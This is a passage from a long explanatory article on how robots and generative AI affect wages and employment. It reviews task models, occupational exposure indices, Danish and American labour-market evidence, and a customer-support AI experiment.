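| | Average real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks software left for workers. Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work, such as basic bookkeeping, leaving problems and decisions that require training. They took over the more expert part of inventory clerks' work, such as checking stock against specifications, leaving counting, stocking and weighing. Pay rose for accounting clerks because fewer people could do the remaining work, and fell for inventory clerks because almost anyone could, so more people entered the occupation.

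In standard task models, firms can give each task to whichever worker does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson instead assume that each worker must do all of an occupation's tasks that are not automated. They give the example of travel expenses, which most professionals claim themselves because only the traveller knows why the expense arose.

They number occupations from 0 to 1 according to the most expert task in each. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task up to level *e*, and machines can do expert tasks up to level *I*. Someone can therefore enter occupation φ if either *e* or *I* is at least φ. Every occupation also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and machines cannot. Machines' share of an occupation's costs is

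min(φ, I) ÷ [θ(1 − φ) + φ]

where θ, which is greater than 1, sets the amount of generic work.

If θ is 2 and better technology raises *I* from 0.25 to 0.35, machines' share of costs in occupation 0.8 rises from 21% to 29%. Workers still need expertise of 0.8 to enter, and those who have it become more productive, which tends to raise their pay. Occupation 0.3 loses fewer tasks, and machines' share of its costs rises only from 15% to 18%. But machines can now do all of its expert tasks, so anyone can enter, and pay falls to the level of other jobs that need no training. In this model, automation always raises total output and always makes some workers worse off.

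To test the idea, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise a task requires using the vocabulary of official job descriptions, reasoning that rare words belonging to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, indicate specialized knowledge. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained, then related these changes to pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

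Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained simple ones, and rose in those that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction. Separately, occupations that gained tasks overall employed more people and paid more, while those that lost tasks employed fewer people but did not pay less. However, when Autor and Thompson looked only at exposure to losing routine tasks, a larger loss did lower pay, as the task model predicts.

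An occupation's average pay can also rise because its lowest-paid members leave. The United States had about half a million fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980, and if the least skilled left, the 39% increase in average pay overstates the raises that continuing clerks received. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of clerks may also have fallen because software let fewer of them do all the bookkeeping firms needed. Acemoglu and Restrepo's worker groups include people who left an occupation, so a group's pay can fall even though pay rises in the occupation that many of its members left.

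### Who is exposed to robots and who to AI

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the same argument to AI, so the outcome for each occupation would depend on whether AI removes the expert or the simple part of the work. Most measures of AI exposure record only how much of the work AI could do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, builds its measure from O\*NET, a US government database of tasks in about 800 occupations, and from records of how people use Claude. Since AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom, teachers count as less exposed than people who could do their whole job remotely. The score doesn't show whether a teacher who no longer grades homework will earn more or less. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) present this problem to students as the question of whether "good exposure" exists.

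In 2019, Michael Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to score occupations separately for their exposure to robots, software and AI. The robot scores reflect older machines that did structured, repetitive tasks, mostly in factories. Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports that Webb's AI scores rise strongly with an occupation's average pay, and that Webb expected AI to narrow wage inequality except at the very top. His forecast assumes that AI will lower pay in the jobs exposed to it, as earlier automation did.

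Exposure scores often conflict. Webb's patent scores correlate at only 0.31 with another widely used set, which Edward Felten and co-authors built by linking AI applications to the abilities that jobs require. Schaal's own index rates 19,000 tasks on criteria such as how much people differ in their ability to do them and how much training data exists. It ranks managers, scientists and engineers as the most exposed, and maintenance, farm and construction workers as the least. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) also finds higher exposure in well-paid jobs that require more education.

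Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, put robots and AI on the same scale. They listed 16 things that robots might do, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to each of 52 human abilities. They then scored each occupation by how much it depends on those abilities and compared the results with Felten's AI scores for 682 occupations. The table shows averages for some of the 22 job families, in standard deviations above or below the average occupation.

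| Job family | Robot exposure | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving materials | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Factory production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Healthcare practitioners | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Management | −0.92 | +1.01 |
| Computing and mathematics | −1.11 | +1.45 |
| Law | −1.43 | +1.39 |

The rankings of the 22 families by robot exposure and by AI exposure are almost exact opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Robot exposure tends to be lower in families with higher pay (−0.42) and, more strongly, in those that require more education (−0.71), while AI exposure tends to rise with both. Factory workers rank high on robot exposure and office workers on AI exposure, though the older research put both in the "routine" category. About 18% of workers are in industries with high robot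 exposure, and 43% are in industries with high AI exposure.

Sartor and colleagues' robot scores are for machines that developers hope to build, which could handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. The scores leave out cost and regulation and don't show whether a robot would replace a worker or help one. The AI exposure scores have a similar weakness, which appears when workers with relevant experience judge how often language models complete tasks acceptably without human edits. Lawyers have the second-highest AI exposure of the 22 job families but rank only tenth on this test. Although AI could save time on 85% of legal tasks, workers accepted only about half of its output. The test averages results from 41 models released between 2023 and 2025, so it understates what current models can do.

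Cost matters much more for robots than for AI. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines robots broadly, as autonomous machines that sense and act, including driverless cars. Such robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which take up 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능* (최, 2026), gives the example of welding. A robot can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks quality, and automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

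Anthropic estimates that robots will take 40 years to compete on cost for 10% of tasks if prices keep falling at their past rate. According to the Korean report, that rate is about 3% a year, so robots would cost about 30% of today's price after 40 years. If prices were 20% lower today, robots would still compete on cost for only 0.8% of working hours.

Anthropic also compared occupations over the past 50 years and found that wages and employment in those most exposed to robots fell relative to other jobs. This is limited evidence that robots caused the declines. Drivers are among the most exposed workers, but robots could not drive on public roads for most of that period, so robots cannot explain much of the change in drivers' pay. The exposed workers are also more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less. Dedicated machinery, imports and the decline of unions may have affected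 the same people.

### The case for applying the robot findings to AI

The task model applies to any kind of machine, so robot arms, payroll programs and AI systems all displace workers and raise output. The 2022 estimates suggest that software lowers a group's pay as much per lost task as robots do, and if so, AI might too. On this view, clerks, programmers and analysts whose tasks AI takes over will see their pay fall relative to that of other workers. Their real pay will also fall unless the savings from AI are large or the workers can easily move to other work.

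Peterson's model of schools assumes that AI devalues the skills it makes easier to teach. To test this, he ran a pilot survey in which 20 educators rated how much AI would help in teaching various skills, and compared their ratings with an index of how replaceable each skill will be in five to ten years. The rank correlation across 90 skills was moderate, at 0.38. But a language model produced the index, and the test used no wage data, so the prediction that pay for these skills will fall still relies on the analogy with robots.

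Peterson also considers the possibility that AI will make basic programming knowledge more useful but intermediate ability less valuable. Schools that train pupils to the intermediate level would then be preparing them for the work that AI can most easily do. This possibility is closer to Autor and Thompson's account than to a simple displacement effect, because the outcome depends on which part of a skill AI replaces.

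The analogy between robots and AI is strongest for the direction of change in relative pay. The size of the effect and whether real pay falls depend on conditions that may differ between the two, including the cost of adding more machines.

### Copying, speed and who loses tasks

Schaal points out that robots are physical and that two factories cannot use the same one at once, while any number of firms can use the same AI program. Each factory also has to pay specialists to install and maintain its robots, whereas an extra user of a trained AI model mainly needs computing power. AI is therefore closer to the task model's case of plentiful machines, in which the average wage never falls.

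AI may also save more per task than robots do. In the earlier example with three groups of workers who could not switch tasks, plentiful machines that saved 30% lowered routine specialists' real pay by 5.5%. If the machines save 90% instead, the specialists' real pay rises by 1%, while everyone else's rises by 11%. The specialists still fall 10 percentage points behind, so robots and AI could have the same effect on relative pay but opposite effects on real pay.

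These gains depend on competition and on the supply of computing power. If a few AI developers charge close to what a worker costs, users save little and the developers keep most of the gain. The supply of computer chips and electricity is harder to increase than the number of copies of a program, so their owners would receive part of the gain if demand exceeded supply.

Workers lose more when a technology spreads quickly. German factories adjusted to robots over two decades, largely by hiring fewer young people. Employers can't adjust that way if an occupation shrinks within three years. In Humlum's Danish model, production workers' wage loss from robots was about eight times as large when nobody could change occupation.

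It isn't yet clear that AI will spread so fast through the economy. Sartor and colleagues cite research finding that only 11% of S&P 500 companies have deeply integrated AI. Some firms have moved much faster. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a code editor, worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic develops these agents itself, so other companies will probably take longer.

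AI also reaches better-paid workers, so the expected pattern of wage losses is different. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots mostly lowered the pay of low- and middle-wage workers. If AI displaced workers in law, management and programming in the same way, pay gaps would narrow. Firms have more to gain from automating licensed professions because these jobs carry wage premiums, but licensing rules may stop them from replacing a lawyer with a program, a protection that assemblers did not have.

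Finally, AI might help inexperienced workers by advising them on things they could previously learn only through years of practice, whereas a welding robot does not teach anyone to weld. The experiments that test this idea measure output more often than wages, and higher output raises a novice's pay only if employers have to compete for novices.

### What different economists expect for pay

David Autor argues that AI could rebuild middle-skill jobs. According to the business news site Quartz, he thinks AI could improve work for people without college degrees, reduce inequality, and lower the cost of healthcare, education and legal advice. AI would do this by giving more people the information and guidance to make decisions that only highly trained experts make now. For example, a nurse might diagnose and treat conditions that currently require a doctor. Autor also expects new kinds of work,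 since most of today's jobs did not exist before automation.

As with inventory clerks, automating an expert task in Autor and Thompson's model lowers the pay of workers already in the occupation and raises the pay of less expert workers who can now join it. On Autor's view, nurses who take on doctors' work would therefore earn more, and some doctors would earn less than they otherwise would have. Patients would pay lower prices. The prediction fails if AI does so much of the work that employers need neither a nurse nor a doctor, or if so many people can do the remaining work that it pays no more than a job that requires no training.

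In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He calculates this by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will take over by the average saving on each. In the task model, a gain this small would do little to offset displacement. He expects AI to widen wage gaps less than earlier automation did, because exposure is spread more evenly across groups of workers. But he sees no sign that AI will narrow them, and he expects owners of capital to gain relative to workers.

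Acemoglu estimated the share of tasks AI would take over and the saving on each from evidence on the AI of 2024 and earlier. If AI took over a fifth of tasks and saved 30% on each, the same method would give a gain of 6%. Agents that can complete long pieces of work make that share easier to imagine, but firms still have to reorganize around them before they achieve the saving.

David Bloom, Klaus Prettner and co-authors treat robots and AI as separate kinds of capital in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium*. In their model, robots mainly replace low-skilled workers, and AI mainly does the work of high-skilled ones. AI lowers the skill premium (the pay of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones) if it can replace high-skilled workers more easily than low-skilled workers can.

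A simplified example shows why. Suppose output is the square root of the product of low-skilled and high-skilled work, there are no machines at first, and pay equals what the last worker adds. Suppose also that robots are perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers and AI for high-skilled workers.

| Machines added | Output | Low-skilled pay | High-skilled pay | Skill premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
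| Robots equal to 10% of low-skilled workers | +4.9% | −4.7% | +4.9% | +10.0% |
| AI equal to 10% of high-skilled workers | +4.9% | +4.9% | −4.7% | −9.1% |
| Both | +10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, robots and AI each lower the pay of the workers they replace, but they have opposite effects on the skill premium. If firms add both, their effects on pay cancel, and the whole gain in output goes to the owners of the machines. The model is less useful here because it sorts people by skill rather than by task. Many office clerks have no degree but are more exposed to AI than to robots, so AI could lower the pay of some low-skilled workers too.

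More extreme predictions assume that AI will become a general substitute for human work. Anthropic cites Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh for a scenario in which output doubles but wages collapse. Caselli and Manning's proof excludes this scenario by assuming that labour remains scarce. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive model of the American economy in 2030, gives milder results under most assumptions. In the model, wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry, even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer only when growth is faster than any in history.

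### What "routine" means for AI agents

Language models learn from examples, so they can draft a contract or find a fault in a program without anyone having written down the rules. If "routine" means work that follows explicit rules, AI takes over much work that isn't routine. If it means any work a machine can do, the claim that machines replace routine work is true by definition, and the category grows with each new model.

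The older meaning is more useful because it keeps evidence about different kinds of work separate. Findings about routine-task specialists describe assemblers and bookkeepers between about 1980 and 2016. Applying them to a programmer in 2026 means assuming that workers suffer the same loss of pay when a machine takes over work that requires judgement, and neither the robot studies nor the software studies have tested that.

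People's use of AI agents suggests a different dividing line between human and machine work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

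This fits the pattern of the accounting clerks, where the machine does the simpler part of the job and the remaining work requires more expertise. Wilmers and colleagues find similar signs at Anthropic, where junior roles make up a smaller share of technical hiring and hiring managers put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy relative to technical knowledge. People's attention is scarce there, since reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half their working week. If other firms follow, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts fewer programmers, higher average pay for those who remain, and fewer ways in for beginners.

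But the same data on coding sessions also fit the case of the inventory clerks. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks with the agent's help. If writing code was the expert part of a programmer's job, AI has removed the barrier that kept other people out, and pay for ordinary programming should fall as more of them do it. Pay may rise for people who can design and check large systems while it falls for those who turn clear instructions into code. Both groups get the same exposure score if they share a job title.

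## Measured wage effects of generative AI

Economists have compared pay before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their results conflict. In Denmark, using chatbots had no effect on people's earnings. In American payroll records, employment of young people has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, but base pay has changed little. An American investment firm reports weaker pay and no job losses, but its headline figure is hard to reconcile with its own tables.

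### Chatbot users in Denmark

The Danish evidence is the most direct because the researchers know who uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers, journalists and teachers. They ran the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and each time about 25,000 of the 115,000 people they invited gave complete answers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. (Anders Humlum also wrote the study of Danish robots.)

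Chatbot users earn more than non-users in the same occupation who are of the same sex and similar age and experience. The gap is about 9% if their employer encourages chatbot use and 4% if it doesn't. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused them. Humlum and Vestergaard removed them with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in non-users' pay from the change in users' pay. For example, if users' pay rose from 436 to 458 and non-users' from 400 to 420, both rose by 5%, so the estimated effect of chatbots would be zero even though users earn 9% more.

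Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates are close to zero for earnings, hours and hourly wages, and they rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. The first version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%. Daily users, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, and people with new AI-related duties fared no differently. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

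Rigid pay does not adequately explain the lack of a detectable wage effect. Most workers in the study negotiate pay with their employer every year, and the result was the same for software developers, whose pay is flexible, as for teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. Time savings averaged only 3% in the 2025 version, so even if employers had passed on half of the savings as higher pay, wages would have risen by 1.5%, too little for the study to detect. About 85% of users also moved at least some of the saved time to other tasks, including new ones such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI.

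### What comparing users with non-users leaves out

Like the comparisons of towns with and without robots, this method misses anything that changes pay for both groups. If AI lowered the price of legal drafting, for example, lawyers' pay could fall whether or not they used it. To check for such an effect, Humlum and Vestergaard tracked the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which held steady at 20%. In their survey, 99.5% of non-users and 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. They also argue, using a model, that adopters affect other people's pay only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither did.

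The model is the weakest of these arguments, because demand for an occupation can also fall when people outside it use AI, for example when clients use a chatbot instead of hiring someone. The steady share of earnings is better evidence against a large general loss, at least through 2024.

The worker estimates also leave out people who had left the 11 occupations by June 2024, because the sample includes only people who held a job in one of them that month. To cover those who had left, Humlum and Vestergaard followed everyone who worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT was released, wherever they went afterwards. Staff of employers that encouraged chatbot use worked as many hours as staff of other employers and were no more likely to change occupation.

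Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024 they had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means more of them were new to it. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This may be a sign that chatbots help people enter better-paid work, as Humlum and Vestergaard believe, but people often change occupation for higher pay, and the comparison is with Danish employees in general rather than with non-users who also switched. The higher pay of the new occupations accounts for only 3 of the 12 points.

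### Young workers in American payroll records

American evidence points to fewer jobs for beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, was first released in August 2025 and uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026. By then, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

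Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations with the highest exposure and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 19% relative to the rest. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economy as a whole shows no widespread job loss associated with AI.

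Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. The 2026 revision also reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

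Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that base pay has changed much less than employment. This is weaker evidence about pay than it seems. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income. Employers who hire fewer beginners may also choose the strongest candidates, which would keep average pay from falling even if any given applicant were offered less. Pay records also miss any loss to young people whom employers never hired, as they do in the German robot studies.

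The researchers call these patterns descriptive and say they can't determine how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and higher interest rates and remote work don't appear to explain it. But it shrinks when they account for education, is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and was partly visible before generative AI came into wide use. The earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported a 16% relative decline after accounting for changes affecting each firm as a whole. In the revision, estimates of this type also show a relative decline but depend more on the choice of method.

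Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish data, unlike the American data, show which employers encouraged chatbots. Young people's share of employment in the exposed Danish occupations fell too, by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of roughly 8%, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even the largest effect consistent with their estimates would explain only about 0.14 of the 0.6 points. Employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which would affect workplaces with and without chatbots alike, or the cause may be something other than AI. The Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, and much of the widening in the United States came after that.

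### The Apollo estimate

The strongest claim that AI has already lowered pay comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, by Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They used government wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, and called an occupation highly exposed if people had used Anthropic's Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 qualified. They report that real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7 percentage points lower after 2023, that low earners lost most, and that employment didn't change significantly.

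The 6.7% is an estimate of how far average real pay in 2023–2025 fell short of what the 2015–2022 average would predict, not a difference in annual growth. The regression relates the logarithm of each occupation's real wage to its exposure from 2023 onwards, controlling for lasting differences between occupations and for changes common to all of them in a given year. An occupation that had been losing 1% a year since long before ChatGPT would therefore also show a loss by this method.

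The result changes a great deal with the definition of high exposure.

| Score needed to count as highly exposed | Occupations that qualify | Estimated effect on real pay | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 35 | −1.9% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.7% | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7% | 1.4 |

Edlich and Slok describe the main estimate as lying between the other two, but it is more than three times as large as either. If the seven most exposed occupations lost 1.7% and all 11 lost 6.7% on average, the remaining four must have lost an average of about 15%. Those four are database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants, and the paper lists declines in their real pay of between 0.2% and 5.4% from 2022 to 2024.

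The paper's estimate for blue-collar workers suggests an explanation. None of the 11 occupations is blue-collar, so high and low exposure could not be compared within that group. The main regression may have used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, instead of a yes-or-no category. In that case, 6.7% would be the loss for an occupation in which people used AI for every task, compared with one in which they never used it. The average score is about 0.63 in the 11 occupations and 0.16 in the others, so the gap between the two groups would be about 3%.

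The list of individual occupations doesn't show a general loss of pay either.

| Occupation | AI score | Employment, 2022–2024 | Real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.67 | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts | 0.65 | +7.8% | +2.1% |
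| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −11.5% | −1.5% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives | 0.63 | −0.5% | −1.3% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | +3.7% | −2.7% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Software testers | 0.52 | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | −12.1% | −5.4% |

Average real pay fell by 0.9% in these occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321, a gap of 1.3 points over two years. The rest of the 6.7% must come from 2025 or from relative pay that the exposed occupations had already lost by 2022. For 2025 alone to account for the rest, pay would have had to fall by roughly 18% that year, so most of the remainder probably predates ChatGPT.

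These averages also give every occupation the same weight, although customer service representatives make up nearly half of the workers in these occupations, and software testers and statistical assistants together only about 2%. Weighting each occupation by its size turns the 0.9% fall into a rise of about 0.8%. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, but they assume that customer service representatives lost the same percentage as everyone else.

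### Objections and other occupation studies

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, who blames weak American pay mainly on employers' power, told CNBC that Apollo's sample was too small for a convincing conclusion. According to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC report, he accepts that AI could reduce demand for some jobs and put pressure on their pay. But he says that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other things and raise demand for other workers. The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations would then widen partly because the unexposed ones gained.

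Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points to a similar problem. Construction workers and electricians, whose work AI can hardly do, are in demand to build data centres. Their rising pay makes exposed occupations look worse by comparison, even if AI has taken over none of the exposed workers' tasks. The end of the technology industry's hiring boom would also have held back programmers' jobs and pay, even without AI.

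Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the main American robot studies, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected wages in any industry or group, according to 凤凰网, but he sees growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. He expects that in the United States the eventual damage may appear more in wages than in employment, because workers change jobs easily and have a weak safety net, so those who lose work have to accept lower pay. David Autor objects to exposure as a measure because it doesn't show whether AI takes over the expert or the simple part of a job.

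Other comparisons of occupations are inconclusive. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found no direct link between exposure and pay overall, but signs of pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience. The accounting firm PwC studied more than a billion job advertisements on six continents and, according to Edlich and Slok, found that wages grew much faster, and jobs twice as fast, in roles where AI complements expertise than in roles where it makes entry easier. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts this difference in pay but the opposite difference in employment, because easier entry should bring more people in. The advertisements show the pay offered to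 new hires, and the pay of existing staff may change differently.

Pay could also weaken before AI takes over much work. Phil Camporeale of JPMorgan told Axios that workers in exposed sectors are more anxious to keep their jobs and aren't asking for the raises they once did. The share of Americans who quit their jobs has fallen back to the level of the mid-2010s, which fits this account but also a generally weaker labour market. The nearest parallel in the robot literature is Byambasuren's finding, also fragile, that the threat of robots strengthened employers in eastern Germany.

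### An experiment in customer support

Workplace tests show more consistent gains, but in output rather than wages. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant followed each text chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The company gave it to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

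Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced and least skilled, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the most successful agents, so it passed their methods on to beginners. After two months with the assistant, new agents performed about as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't have it.

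Whether any of this raises pay depends on facts the experiment doesn't cover. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents and a fixed number of customers. If each agent resolves 15% more problems, 87 can do the work, and the employer can cut staff, hire fewer beginners or leave everyone less busy. If lower costs attract more customers, the employer may need all 100 agents or more.

Wages also depend on competition between employers. An agent whose extra output comes from the company's program would lose that gain by moving to a rival without one, so the company has little reason to raise the agent's pay. Once every call centre has the program, a beginner is nearly as useful as an experienced agent, and employers have less reason to pay for experience. Beginners' pay could then rise relative to that of experienced agents while average pay falls.

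The Danish results suggest that gains in output do not quickly become gains in pay. Danes who used chatbots without their employer's encouragement and reported large benefits saw no gain in pay. Economists would usually expect one, because workers who become more productive on their own initiative could take that productivity to another employer. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may find easier or more interesting work rewarding in itself, and that others may overestimate how much time they save.

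Beginners gain most from AI in the experiment but lose jobs in the payroll data. Both findings can be true, because a program that lets a novice work like someone with six months' experience makes each novice more valuable but may also let an experienced worker do without the novice. Which effect occurs depends on whether a person still has to do the job. In customer support, a person did in 2020 and 2021, when the company introduced the program. AI agents that handle a whole conversation make job losses for novices more likely than they were then.

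### The designs side by side

The AI studies differ from the robot studies in several ways that affect how far anyone can compare their results.

| Study | Technology and years | How the researchers measured adoption | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, US areas | Robots, 1990–2007 | Predicted from local industries and European robot use | Areas with less exposure |
| Dauth and colleagues, German workers | Robots, 1994–2014 | Robots in the worker's original industry | Workers from industries with fewer robots |
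| Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, Dutch workers | Robots, 2009–2020 | Employer's robot imports | Workers at other firms, colleagues in other jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbots, 2022–2024 | Survey of workers' use and employers' policies | Non-users in the same occupation |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Generative AI, 2022–2026 | Exposure scores for occupations | People of the same age in less exposed occupations |
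| Edlich and Slok | Generative AI, 2023–2025 | Recorded use of Claude, by occupation | Less exposed occupations |

The most obvious difference is that the AI studies cover less time. The robot studies follow workers or areas for 11 to 20 years, while the longest AI data run for three years and seven months after ChatGPT's release, and the best pay data cover two years. The Danish records also end before AI agents came into wide use, so they reflect the use of chatbots that answered questions and drafted text. Such chatbots take over less of a job than agents that complete assignments.

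The best AI study, by Humlum and Vestergaard, measures adoption more directly than most of the robot research. It asked people whether they use AI, while Acemoglu and Restrepo had to predict how many robots each area had. But chatbot use can range from one question a month to hours of work a day, whereas a welding robot takes over the whole task. Even where Danish employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had tried one but only 28% used one daily. Averaging light and heavy users makes any effect look smaller, although Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect for daily users either.

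Comparing Danish AI users with non-users could hide a loss that AI causes across an occupation, because the non-users may share in it. The American comparison could exaggerate the loss if less exposed occupations gain from data-centre construction or from spending on other goods. Each robot study also has one of these problems, but economists have studied robots with so many designs that comparing the results can reveal errors in individual studies. Nobody has yet measured task displacement from AI and related it to pay, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for earlier automation.

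The workers differ most of all, because few people in these studies specialize in routine tasks the way welders and bookkeepers do. Among the 11 Danish occupations, office clerks come closest, and their pay did not change detectably. Among the 11 American occupations, data entry keyers, medical transcriptionists and statistical assistants do the most clearly routine work. Employment in each of the three fell by 11% to 14% between 2022 and 2024, but real pay rose in one and fell in the other two. The job losses may have begun long before chatbots, and, as with accounting clerks, low-paid workers leaving may have raised average pay.

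### Two years into the robot age

A finding of no wage effect after two years is weak evidence about AI's eventual effect if robots also had no measurable effect that early. Researchers can't repeat the Danish study for the first American robots, because nobody surveyed the people who worked with them and the IFR has no breakdown of American robots by industry before 2004, but later estimates allow a rough comparison. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over 14 years, and Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this lowered local wages by 0.77%. If robots had arrived at a steady rate and wages had responded at once, the loss after two years would have been about 0.1%, far below the 2% that Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out.

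Wage losses were larger among workers whose own employers automated, though perhaps still too small to detect. Bessen and colleagues found that Dutch workers earned about 1% less than others in the year their firm made a large investment in automation of any kind, and 3% less by the fifth year. A study with the Danish margin of error would have missed the first-year loss but probably detected the loss by the fifth year. It would also have missed the 0.8% loss that Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen estimate for routine workers at Dutch firms with robots when they compare each person's pay over time.

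Office computers offer another precedent. In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger showed that Americans who used computers at work in the 1980s earned substantially more than those who didn't. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that much of this gap reflected which workers got to use computers. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same pattern among chatbot users, whose pay advantage disappears once the researchers account for their earlier earnings. Neither Krueger nor DiNardo and Pischke measured how computers later affected the pay of clerks who didn't use them or whose jobs had disappeared.

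AI's wage effects can be expected to appear sooner than those of robots because AI has been adopted more widely. Only 218 of 46,914 Dutch firms had adopted robots by 2020, while about 43% of Danish workers in the exposed occupations said in 2024 that their employer encouraged chatbots. Those occupations' share of Danish earnings held steady, but it would probably have slipped if AI had already lowered their overall pay by several per cent. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 are therefore unlikely to have caused an early, general fall that large, though the evidence does not rule out losses of 1% or 2%, slower effects, or effects from the agents that followed.
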